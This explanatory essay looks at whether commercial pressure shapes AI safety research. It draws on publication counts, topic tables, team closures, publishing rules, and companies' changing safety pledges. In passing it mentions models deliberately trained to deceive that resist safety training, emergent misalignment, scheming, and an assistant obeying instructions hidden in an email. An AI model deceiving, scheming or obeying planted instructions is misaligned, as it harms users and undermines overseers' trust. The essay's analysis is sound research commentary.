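The 1,050 missing papers equal 0.4% of the roughly 258,000 AI publications that Stanford HAI counted in 2024, but about 9% of the roughly 11,500 papers that the ten leading conferences in Silva's count published in an average year. The conference papers are closer to the kind that went missing, though Silva's count and the study behind the 1,050 figure don't cover the same conferences or years.

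The public lost proportionally less of the most influential work. After joining a top firm, researchers became relatively more likely to publish a highly cited AI paper and less likely to publish a highly cited paper on anything else. Companies seem to publish some of their best AI results, while much of the ordinary work is kept internal or never done.

### What the research was about

The study of missing papers comes closest to showing which subjects lost out. Output fell in every branch of AI, most in computer vision and general AI conferences and least in language processing. Outside AI, output fell most in databases, security, robotics and human-computer interaction. Miserocchi and colleagues worry that fewer independent researchers are left to check whether robots behave safely, audit the code of AI systems used in important decisions, or scrutinise AI systems that handle personal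 data.

This is plausible, but they sorted papers by the conference that published them, so a paper on stopping a surgical robot from injuring a patient and a paper on making a warehouse robot faster both count as robotics. They leave the analysis of topics to future work and only hypothesize that subjects such as fairness, or the theory of how opaque models work, will suffer. Akcigit and colleagues likewise say that alignment and safety "may receive less emphasis under commercial incentives", but did not measure this.

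These studies count a professor who leaves a university for Anthropic to study whether models deceive their users the same way as one who leaves for Meta to improve ad targeting. Both appear as researchers lost to industry who now publish less. If the first professor's results stay inside the company, safety research measured by publications will appear to have shrunk, though the actual amount may have grown.

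The move into companies made it possible for commercial demand to redirect AI research, because businesses with customers and investors now employ the researchers and control the computing power. It also took a good deal of research out of public view. Neither change shows that the research turned away from safety. Testing that would require at least a count of papers by subject.

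## How much safety research companies and universities publish, and on what

Leading conferences now accept far more AI safety papers than they did before ChatGPT. By Silva's narrow definition, ten of them accepted 34 safety papers out of 6,946 (0.5%) in 2020 and 1,282 out of 20,160 (6.4%) in 2025. Safety papers outnumbered ethics papers in 2025. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports a similar rise at three of the same conferences, from 0.3% of papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

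Safety's share of papers rose about thirteenfold as AI became a big business. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that commercial demand reduces the amount of safety research, because the share should have fallen if customers and investors simply drew people away from safety. It might still have grown faster without commercial demand.

The counts also don't show that commerce caused the rise. Growth sped up between 2023 and 2024, when the number of safety papers went from 160 to 580. Much of the work for the 2024 papers must have been done in the year or so after ChatGPT's release, when several things changed at once. Companies had a popular product to protect, university researchers had much more capable models to study, and well-known scientists and several governments had begun to warn about catastrophic risks. A yearly count of papers can't separate these causes, and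 Silva did not record whether the authors worked for companies or universities.

### What counts as a safety paper

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 conference papers for keywords about safety and ethics, then had a language model check the matches. They kept 6,442 papers, split almost evenly between the two subjects. Their definition of safety includes robustness, which means keeping a system reliable when inputs are unusual or someone is trying to fool it.

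Silva matched 1,882 of the papers the other team had labelled as safety. Silva had classed only 27% of these as safety, 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. The two teams agreed much more on ethics, where 81% of the matched papers had the same label. A difference between two studies' shares of safety papers therefore can't be treated as a trend.

Both teams also relied on language models to sort the papers, and these models make mistakes. For example, a model could mistake a paper about aligning medical images for one about AI alignment. Silva repeated part of the sorting with another company's model. The two models agreed on whether a paper was about safety or ethics at all for 98% of papers. They agreed on whether that concern was one of the paper's main aims for 85%, but much of that agreement could be chance, since most papers passed this test. One of the researchers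 then judged 131 labels on which the models disagreed and sided with the original model on 96. This check could not catch papers that both models had got wrong.

Such errors affect the size of safety's share more than its trend. Silva's first, looser round of sorting put that share about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year, with the same steep rise.

### Companies and universities compared

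Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six leading American universities. They counted 383 of the 2,540 company papers (15.1%) and 795 of the 6,899 university papers (11.5%) as research on safety and reliability.

Many AI papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues also divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper. Counted this way, the shares were 16% for the companies and 12% for the universities.

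So the organisations with customers and investors devoted more of their published research to safety than the organisations without them. This counts against the view that commercial demand simply crowds safety out, but it depends on a generous definition of safety research. Strauss and colleagues counted work that makes a system functional and helpful as alignment, and they also counted performance tests as safety research. In the abstract of the journal version, they describe the same number of papers as being about "risk and reliability" instead of "safety and reliability", which is probably a better description.

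The comparison also depends on what companies choose to publish. Suppose a company and a university each finish 100 projects, 12 of them on safety. The university publishes everything, so safety makes up 12% of its papers. The company publishes 10 of its 12 safety projects but only 50 of the other 88, because publishing the rest would help its competitors. Safety then makes up 10 of its 60 papers, or about 17%, even though it did no more safety research than the university.

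Companies probably do withhold some commercially valuable research. In an online discussion of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a count of company publications from January 2026, one participant objected that the leading companies rarely share research that makes their best models more capable, while many still publish "commercially useful safety work". Another had expected companies to publish successful results after about six months. Strauss and colleagues found that published research on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and they suspect competition was part of the reason. But it also fell noticeably at three of the six universities, which had no commercial secrets to protect, so some of the fall may come from gaps in the database.

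The companies' lead in published safety research is therefore weak evidence that they do more of it, though it is better evidence that they have not abandoned the subject. They also have a lot of influence over safety research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for their safety and reliability papers than any of the six universities did, so topics these companies neglect are likely to get less attention elsewhere.

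### Which topics companies choose

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked at the topics more closely. They collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. They put each paper in a single category and then considered three reasons a company might have for working on that category:

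- **Reputation:** the research could attract customers and skilled staff, or prevent an embarrassing incident.
- **Regulation:** the research could help the company comply with present or future law.
- **Usefulness:** the research could make the company's products better.

The table gives the four largest categories, followed by three that they expected companies to go on neglecting.

| Topic | Papers | Share | Main incentives, as Delaney and colleagues judged them |
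|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback: making better use of people's judgements in training | 31 | 39% | Makes products much more helpful and less offensive |
| Mechanistic interpretability: working out what a model's internal numbers mean | 19 | 24% | Impresses technical recruits and may help in designing better models |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Allows companies to sell AI for higher-stakes uses |
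| Safety evaluations: testing models for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | 11% | Gives regulators and the public evidence of safety |
| Safety by design: building systems whose safety follows from their structure | 2 | 3% | Pays off slowly and may produce less capable systems |
| Model organisms: deliberately building misaligned models to study | 1 | 1% | Risks alarming publicity, new regulation and legal liability |
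| Multi-agent safety: preventing harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% | Useful, but nobody knows which company to blame for a failure |

The remaining eight papers dealt with honesty, with models that seek power, and with removing dangerous knowledge from a model.

The table broadly fits the idea that demand influences the choice of topic. Human feedback is the largest category and has the clearest benefit to products. Interpretability fits less well, because it is the second largest category even though most customers would never notice progress in it. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the company's values and history more than its commercial incentives. They left such values out of their analysis. The same people sorted the papers and judged the incentives, so a good fit between the two is weaker evidence.

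The European Union's AI Act requires developers of some general-purpose models to evaluate them, so a company may study evaluation because of the law rather than commercial demand. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies also have a reason to write the tests themselves, since they can make them easy to pass. A large number of company papers on evaluation is therefore poor evidence that the evaluations are strict.

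Work on human feedback raises a different problem, because methods such as RLHF make a model both safer and easier to sell. Excluding the whole category as product development would leave 49 of the 80 papers, but it would go too far, because the category also includes work on "debate", in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Researchers hope debate will let people supervise systems that know more than they do, but in 2024 it was still too undeveloped to help with any product on sale.

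Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the parts of this category that were ready to use, because these would pay off sooner and more reliably. If they were right, commercial demand could narrow the research within a safety topic even as the topic grew, and a table like this one would not show it.

The numbers are also so small that a single paper is more than 1% of the total. Delaney and colleagues had to correct an earlier version after faults in their code left out relevant papers. The count may understate robustness research, since publishing a defence can help people get past it, which gives researchers a reason to withhold it. The count certainly understates multi-agent safety research. The search missed a set of tests DeepMind had built for how AI agents cooperate, partly because some titles lacked the right keywords.

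### Testing the forecast

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect three very different topics, each with a feature that makes it unattractive to a company.

The term "model organism" comes from biology, where researchers study mice because some experiments on people would be too difficult or dangerous. In AI, researchers might train a fairly simple model to deceive, then check whether ordinary safety training removes the deception. In one such experiment, the training mostly failed to remove it. A company that publishes this kind of result may frighten its customers and find it harder to argue in court that it didn't know about the danger.

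Multi-agent failures can happen even when every system works as its maker intended. Delaney and colleagues give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when interactions between automated trading programs helped to briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the American stock market. It is hard to say whose program is responsible for such an event, so no single company has much reason to prevent it.

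Safety by design would mean moving away from the methods that companies already know how to profit from. Delaney and colleagues also noted that nobody, even in universities, had a well-researched alternative.

They qualified the forecast by noting that Anthropic's researchers had pioneered model organisms and might continue with them regardless of the incentives, and that DeepMind was already doing relevant work on multi-agent safety.

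The forecast did badly on model organisms. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists some of the year's public research from the large companies, including 21 items from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind and 13 from OpenAI. The OpenAI items include work on "emergent misalignment", which happens when training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated ways. To study it, researchers usually have to produce a misaligned model on purpose, and that model is effectively a model organism. Another OpenAI item is about training against scheming, which is when a model hides what it is trying to do. OpenAI and Anthropic also carried out a joint alignment evaluation.

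The companies' incentives may have changed, because a business customer who trains a model on its own flawed data doesn't want the model to start misbehaving on other tasks. The list therefore doesn't show that the companies ignored their incentives. It also can't show what share of company research goes to model organisms, because it is only a selection.

The evidence on the other two topics fits the forecast better, but it doesn't separate companies from universities. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva found at the ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, only 19 were mainly about multi-agent safety. Another 37 were about agent foundations, the attempt to define ideas such as "agency" mathematically. Delaney and colleagues include this work in safety by design. Silva put only three papers under model organisms.

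That makes 59 papers, or 2.7% of the total. Delaney and colleagues had found three papers out of 80, or 3.8%, on roughly the same topics. The categories don't match exactly, and Silva left out workshops and preprints (papers posted online before peer review), where new topics often appear first. Even so, these figures don't show that companies neglect these topics more than the rest of the field does. Academics also have reasons to prefer projects that will produce a publishable result within a year.

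Agent foundations also lost share without losing researchers. It fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, although the number of papers rose from six to about eight. Almost all the growth was in other topics, such as attacking language models to find their weaknesses and training them to behave better. Silva links this growth to the spread of chatbots. Commercial products may well have determined where new researchers went, but they didn't shrink the older subject.

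The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit with no customers, was long one of the main supporters of agent foundations. It moved away from that work because it had become pessimistic about getting significant results in time.

### Harm after release

Strauss and colleagues were most worried about deployment-stage research, the study of how AI systems behave and what harm they do once people use them. They searched the titles and abstracts of all 9,439 papers for words related to high-risk uses and harms, such as "clinician", "phishing" and "persuasive". After they divided credit for the papers among institutions, these words appeared in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers.

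The difference is small, but the difference in the subjects they publish on is more interesting. The following shares are each group's count for a subject divided by its total number of papers.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Medicine | 0.6% | 1.5% |
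| Finance | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Relative to their output, companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities and about misinformation only a third as often. This fits the theory of externalities, since invented facts annoy the customer while phishing mostly harms other people. Without accuracy papers, the overall gap widens to about 3% for companies against 5% for universities. However, these shares rest on very few papers, with companies publishing 24 on accuracy and eight on misinformation.

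The keyword search also picked up papers that weren't about safety. Only 18% of the papers that matched on finance, and 26% of those that matched on medicine, were about safety or reliability, so a paper on forecasting share prices could count as research on a high-risk area. The 4% and 6% are therefore not shares of safety research. The search probably missed relevant papers too. When Strauss and colleagues used two AI models to examine the papers on testing, the models rated between 15% and 35% as dealing seriously with what happens after release.

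Commercial demand also doesn't fully explain the gap, which is nearly as large at universities. Academics have no product to protect, but without the companies' data they may have to rely on news reports or a few published collections of conversations. Silva found that fewer than 1% of safety papers drew on systems in use. Even in ethics, where researchers have studied such systems for longer, the figure was only about 5%.

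Strauss and colleagues suggest another cause besides commercial incentives, the belief that the greatest danger lies in the model itself and could one day be catastrophic. Many people at the leading AI companies hold this belief, and it would lead them to study models before release even if nobody were buying the models. Strauss and colleagues' counts can't show how much each cause contributed.

A lack of papers doesn't always mean a lack of work, either. They found only four papers on moderating or filtering a system's output, although companies routinely put filters on their chatbots. Somebody at those companies must be studying whether the filters work. The public can't check the results, which is a serious but separate problem.

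### Did AI research become narrower?

People worried that companies were narrowing AI research even before ChatGPT. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) examined AI preprints posted up to August 2020. It used a statistical model to group words that tended to appear together into more than 500 topics, then measured the diversity of these topics in three ways.

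The first measure is balance, or how evenly the research is spread over the topics. One version adds up the squares of each topic's share of the research. Four topics with 25% each give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one topic has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the result is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. A higher number means the research is more concentrated and so less diverse.

Another measure, named after the economist Martin Weitzman, adds up how different the topics are from each other and ignores how many papers each topic has. A field with 98% of its papers on image recognition and 1% each on ethics and proving theorems scores the same as a field split evenly among the three.

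For each pair of topics, the Rao-Stirling measure multiplies the two topics' shares by the distance between them, then adds up the results. Topics are far apart if they rarely appear in the same paper. Two topics with a share of 0.5 each score 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 at a distance of 0.2, and 0.2 at a distance of 0.8.

Diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then stalled from 2017 on the balance and Rao-Stirling measures. The Weitzman measure rose earlier and also mostly levelled off. Klinger and colleagues found much the same pattern when they changed how they selected papers and identified topics, though some versions showed a decline, so "stalled" is a safer description than "narrowed". The stall began five years before ChatGPT, when the AI laboratories had little to sell directly, although Google and Facebook already used AI in their search and advertising businesses.

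Klinger and colleagues compared papers that had a company author with all other papers by repeatedly drawing samples of 1,000 from each group. The company papers were less diverse in topic by every measure used. They were more often about language, computer vision, recommendations, advertising and the hardware behind deep learning, and less often about health, older AI methods, and ethics and law.

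The results for individual organisations are much weaker. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations, adjusting for how many papers each had published, and made 18 estimates of the effect of being a company. Fifteen were negative, meaning that companies' research was narrower, but only five were more than twice their standard error, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The published table also marks an estimate of almost zero as statistically significant, which must be a mistake.

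Three of those five estimates also come from versions that adjust separately for each organisation. That adjustment already removes any lasting difference between companies and universities, so it's unclear what the remaining "company effect" measures. Only two of the nine simpler versions give a clear result.

MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford were among the organisations with the narrowest research, as were Google and Microsoft, though the estimates for single organisations are very uncertain. These four universities were also among those that wrote the most papers with companies. Company money and computing power may have narrowed their research, or the universities and companies may have worked together because they both wanted to lead in deep learning.

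This also affects the comparison by Strauss and colleagues, whose six universities include the same four. Because they compared companies with the universities that most resemble companies, they may have underestimated how much company research differs from university research in general.

Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and don't claim that companies caused the stall. Companies took part in less than a fifth of the research, and their share had not grown much in the years before 2020, so they could hardly have narrowed the field through their own papers alone. They would have had to influence other people's work, which is possible, since papers with a company author received about twice as many citations on average.

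Another early study found less difference between companies and universities. Hagendorff and Meding searched 10,000 machine learning papers from 2015 to 2019 for words about social impact and found no significant difference between company and university papers, according to *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023). However, academic papers took up fashionable technical terms about two years later than company papers, which fits the idea that universities follow companies' lead.

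A narrower range of topics doesn't always mean less safety research. Klinger and colleagues found that companies specialised in adversarial examples, among other topics. These are inputs that somebody has altered to fool a model. For example, changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice can make a model mistake one object for another. Companies have a reason to study this because people attack their products, but the research also helps anyone who wants to stop a model from being tricked into doing something dangerous.

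## What company decisions and staff departures show

Company documents, journalists and researchers who resigned have revealed some of the projects that companies turned down, and why, which counts of papers can't show. This evidence is more direct than any count, but most of the people who provide it care what impression it gives. Companies know that customers and regulators will read the reasons they publish, and people who resign in protest have usually lost an argument within the company.

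Most of these events also have several possible causes. A company might cut safety work because customers or investors reward something else. It might also do so because its government wants to stay ahead of China, because of what its founders believe about AI, or because a manager is reorganizing the staff.

### Two closed teams at OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, led it. OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would give the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. Less than a year later both leaders resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

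Leike complained that the team had struggled to get computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that the team never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips.

The promise was vague. One of these people said that nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team only 1% or 2% in the first year and still kept its promise. The refused requests are therefore better evidence that the team was a low priority than the missing 20%.

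Commercial demand could explain the refusals, since chips running a safety experiment can't serve paying customers at the same time. Office politics could explain them too. Sutskever sat on OpenAI's board and voted in November 2023 to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after that, and sources also said nobody else on the team had enough influence to get it more chips. Another said the problems had existed from the start. If so, the boardroom dispute can't be the whole cause. Both explanations may be right, because a team that brings in no revenue depends heavily on support from someone powerful in the company.

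Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company had to keep improving its safety work. They described an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theories about controlling future ones. This approach fits the claim that demand shifts research topics, since testing the next model helps get it on sale. It is also scientifically reasonable, because researchers can learn things from a real system that theory would miss. Lawfare concluded that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously, but that is hard to establish from the closure alone, since some researchers may have continued similar work elsewhere in the company.

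In February 2026 OpenAI closed another team with "alignment" in its name. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". The team was meant to promote OpenAI's mission of making artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI as capable as a person) benefit everyone. TechCrunch, as quoted by Ftrain, described its job as communicating that mission to the public and to OpenAI's staff. Ordinary reorganisation explains this well enough, and the closure shouldn't count as a second cut to alignment research.

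### Counting safety staff

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, puts them at roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. That percentage is a share of all employees, so it does not measure safety's share of research.

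Estimates for OpenAI alone show how much depends on who counts as safety staff.

| Who was counted at OpenAI | Estimate |
|---|---|
| People working on the safety of AGI, before departures in 2024 (Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee) | 30 |
| The same group in August 2024 (Kokotajlo) | 16 |
| Technical safety researchers, 2025 (*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*) | 15 |
| Full-time safety staff, March 2026 (Olson, as summarised by Mentat) | 200 |

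Kokotajlo gave the first two figures to Fortune (2024). The third, from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, is in full-time equivalents rather than headcount. OpenAI may have hired many safety staff by 2026, but the last figure probably also includes people who protect current products.

A 2025 account by Calvin French-Owen, who worked at OpenAI, would explain much of the difference. In a passage quoted in the online essay *On closed-door AI safety research*, French-Owen described many people building safety systems, mostly for practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons, with less attention to AI systems seeking power. If that is right, OpenAI could have far more safety staff than in 2023 but fewer people working on the problem it created Superalignment to solve.

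Computing budgets are even harder to compare, because the 20% was a promise and Kahn's sources gave no figure for what the team actually received.

### Rules about publishing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. *On closed-door AI safety research* summarises the new rules. Researchers had to wait six months before releasing "strategic" papers on generative AI, and had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4.

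Commercial demand explains this better than worry about China or fear of catastrophe does. A government worried about China might want to keep powerful methods secret, but it would have little reason to care whether a paper made Gemini look worse than another American model. Someone who feared catastrophe would want people to know about a safety problem.

Accounts from other companies are mixed. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said most of its work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) gets published, but that colleagues might feel more pressure. Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI, described resistance to research that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher there said it had become much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution. One Anthropic researcher said the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt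 it commercially, though it did not publish everything.

These are a few people's recollections, and there are innocent reasons not to publish. Writing a good paper takes time, and a paper on how to break a model's safeguards could help criminals.

The essay cites a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues in which people at self-driving car companies described safety knowledge from crashes as a competitive advantage. If customers will pay for safer AI, a company has reason to do more safety research but also to hide the results from its rivals. Demand for safety could then improve one company's product while leaving everyone else's more dangerous than necessary.

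### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model would need at each. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

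Anthropic's original promise was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that would have let the company relax its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. The new policy leaves existing safeguards in place. For future ones, Anthropic now promises more modest safeguards unless its rivals adopt strong ones or it has a clear lead, whereas it used to promise strong safeguards unless its rivals fell short.

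Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often left it unclear whether a model had reached a dangerous level, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards. One of these was protection against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers impossible at present. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that "heightened competition" was part of the reason.

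Competition clearly played a part, but companies can compete for influence as well as for customers and investors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. That argument rests more on the founders' beliefs about AI than on sales. The commercial motive and the desire for influence are hard to separate, because a company that stopped releasing new models would lose both revenue and influence.

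Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control, which suggests that sales aren't the whole explanation. A company that cared only about revenue would have little reason to promise this, since delay costs even a leader money. However, the promise has no effect unless Anthropic gets that far ahead, and it lapses once the company no longer believes its lead is significant.

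Anthropic also acknowledged in the policy that safety work can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". This deserves more weight than the same remark from a critic, because the company had no reason to exaggerate the conflict. Anthropic said the old policy had pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. If that is right, a strict promise can make safety research urgent for the whole company, and weakening the promise may leave that research to compete for staff like any other project.

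Zvi reports that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its word. Williams and Freund disliked the policy change at first but came to view it more favourably. They note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, since the admission could force a pause. They think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new public risk reports that came with it. They also say that if the problem is competition, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

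### Grades for nine companies

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. On existential safety, which includes keeping control of very advanced AI, no company scored above a D+.

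The institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Because the four companies have different founders, a shared pressure explains this better than any one founder's beliefs. Competition for customers is one such pressure. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* points to another, the rivalry between the United States and China. We can't tell from the companies' similar behaviour which mattered more.

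The grades have limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers are prominent critics with serious worries about advanced AI, and that the grades depend largely on public information. The four companies with the lowest scores, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer the institute's survey, so their grades may partly reflect the lack of a response. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release models so that customers can adapt them and add safeguards.

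All nine companies face commercial pressure, yet their grades range from C+ to F. The reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI but praised Anthropic's tests for scheming in models. Commercial pressure alone therefore doesn't determine how much a company neglects safety. Founders' beliefs, the type of customer and local law could explain some of the difference.

### The case that revenue pays for safety

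Defenders of the companies can argue that revenue pays for much of the safety research. A company with paying customers can hire researchers and let them examine its most capable models before release. It can also afford the computing power to repeat a training run to find out what made the model misbehave.

Business customers also want dependable systems. A bank, for example, can't use an AI assistant that obeys instructions hidden in a stranger's email. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, accepts that customer demand or fear of expensive regulation can give companies a profit motive for safety.

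A reputation for safety can also help a company recruit. Lazzaro (2024) reported that distrust of OpenAI may have been helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, so a resignation from one company can add to safety research at another.

The public may also reward restraint. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon stopped using them. Within days Anthropic's app had risen to the top of Apple's download chart, according to Axios. But OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks hours after the Pentagon's decision, so the military changed suppliers and still got AI models. Because the customer was a government, commercial demand and rivalry between states pushed in the same direction.

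The argument that commercial growth helps safety research is convincing about the amount of research. If a company's revenue triples and the share of revenue it spends on safety falls by half, it still spends 50% more on safety than before. The argument is weaker about which topics get studied, since OpenAI's Superalignment team could not get the chips it asked for even though the company had a very popular product.

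OpenAI's Superalignment team also supports Strauss and colleagues' suggestion that fear of catastrophe shapes company research. OpenAI announced the team as protection against an AI that might kill or enslave people, which ordinary customers were not asking for. It is plausible that OpenAI started the project because people there believed in the danger, and that commercial and political pressure inside the company determined how much support it got.

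### Who leaves and who stays silent

Kokotajlo told Fortune that OpenAI's AGI safety researchers had been "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. The group lost 14 of about 30 people in months. That is a lot, but we would need to know how many of OpenAI's other researchers left over the same period to judge how unusual it was.

Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that two more researchers resigned publicly in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans to explore advertising in ChatGPT. She feared that advertising would reward the company for keeping people engaged, and that the company could use what they had confided to the chatbot to influence them. Her complaint was directly about commercial demand, although most of the harm she described was still a prediction. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote more generally about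 a world in peril and the difficulty of acting on one's values.

Public resignations are a poor guide to what the rest of the staff think. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, and 20 of them believe it neglects safety. If ten of those resign and explain why, the public hears ten complaints. It would hear the same ten complaints if 90 researchers believed this but 80 of them could not afford to leave.

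Former employees may stay silent because of exit agreements, so their silence doesn't show that they were content. Kahn reported that OpenAI's exit agreements barred former employees from criticising the company or mentioning the ban, and let it take back shares they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this and would change it, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. Anthropic now promises in its policy that no such agreement will stop staff from raising safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

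Staff departures are most useful as evidence when the people leaving make specific claims that others can check. Five people backed up the factual claim that the team struggled to get computing power. Leike's remark that safety had come to rank behind products is a judgement that colleagues could reasonably dispute.

### Calls for binding limits

In July 2026, more than 1,100 current employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Signing was voluntary, so the signatories don't represent all staff either, but the letter shows that some people who stay at these companies are worried too.

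The Future of Life Institute notes that by then Anthropic and OpenAI had also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. Their support depended on companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms everyone could verify, and neither offered to stop first.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed a law requiring risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The law would let the government block dangerous training, and might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

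David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for example to keep out competitors, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is somewhat persuasive for compulsory assessments, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. It is less persuasive for the waiting period, because that would slow the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

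If these leaders mean what they say, competition is making them move faster than they think wise. Some of that pressure may come from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead argues that companies avoid cooperating on safety because they fear this law. An agreement to pause could look like an illegal agreement to limit supply. Governments could remove that obstacle without changing customer demand.

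Others question whether Anthropic's leaders deserve the benefit of the doubt. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and it gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The statement's central complaint, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February change to its promise to pause.

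Anthropic's answer to this, in its February policy, is that a careful company that stops alone hands the lead to a less careful one. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute and signed the statement, had already told Axios that the companies were to blame for the race because they had spent years holding up regulation that would have bound them all. Another weakness of Anthropic's answer is that any company with a less careful rival could use it. Companies' lobbying on actual bills is therefore better evidence of what they want than their general calls for restraint. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public statements by leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' positions on legislation.

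## Training methods shaped by what customers reward

Commercial demand can shape a model even if no manager decides to neglect safety, because developers train models partly on what people like. The main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), began as safety research years before developers had chatbots to sell.

### From safety research to product

In 2017 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and colleagues including Leike and Dario Amodei taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. A good backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define with a formula, so they showed a person pairs of short clips of the robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. The robot learned from about 900 of these choices, which took the person less than an hour.

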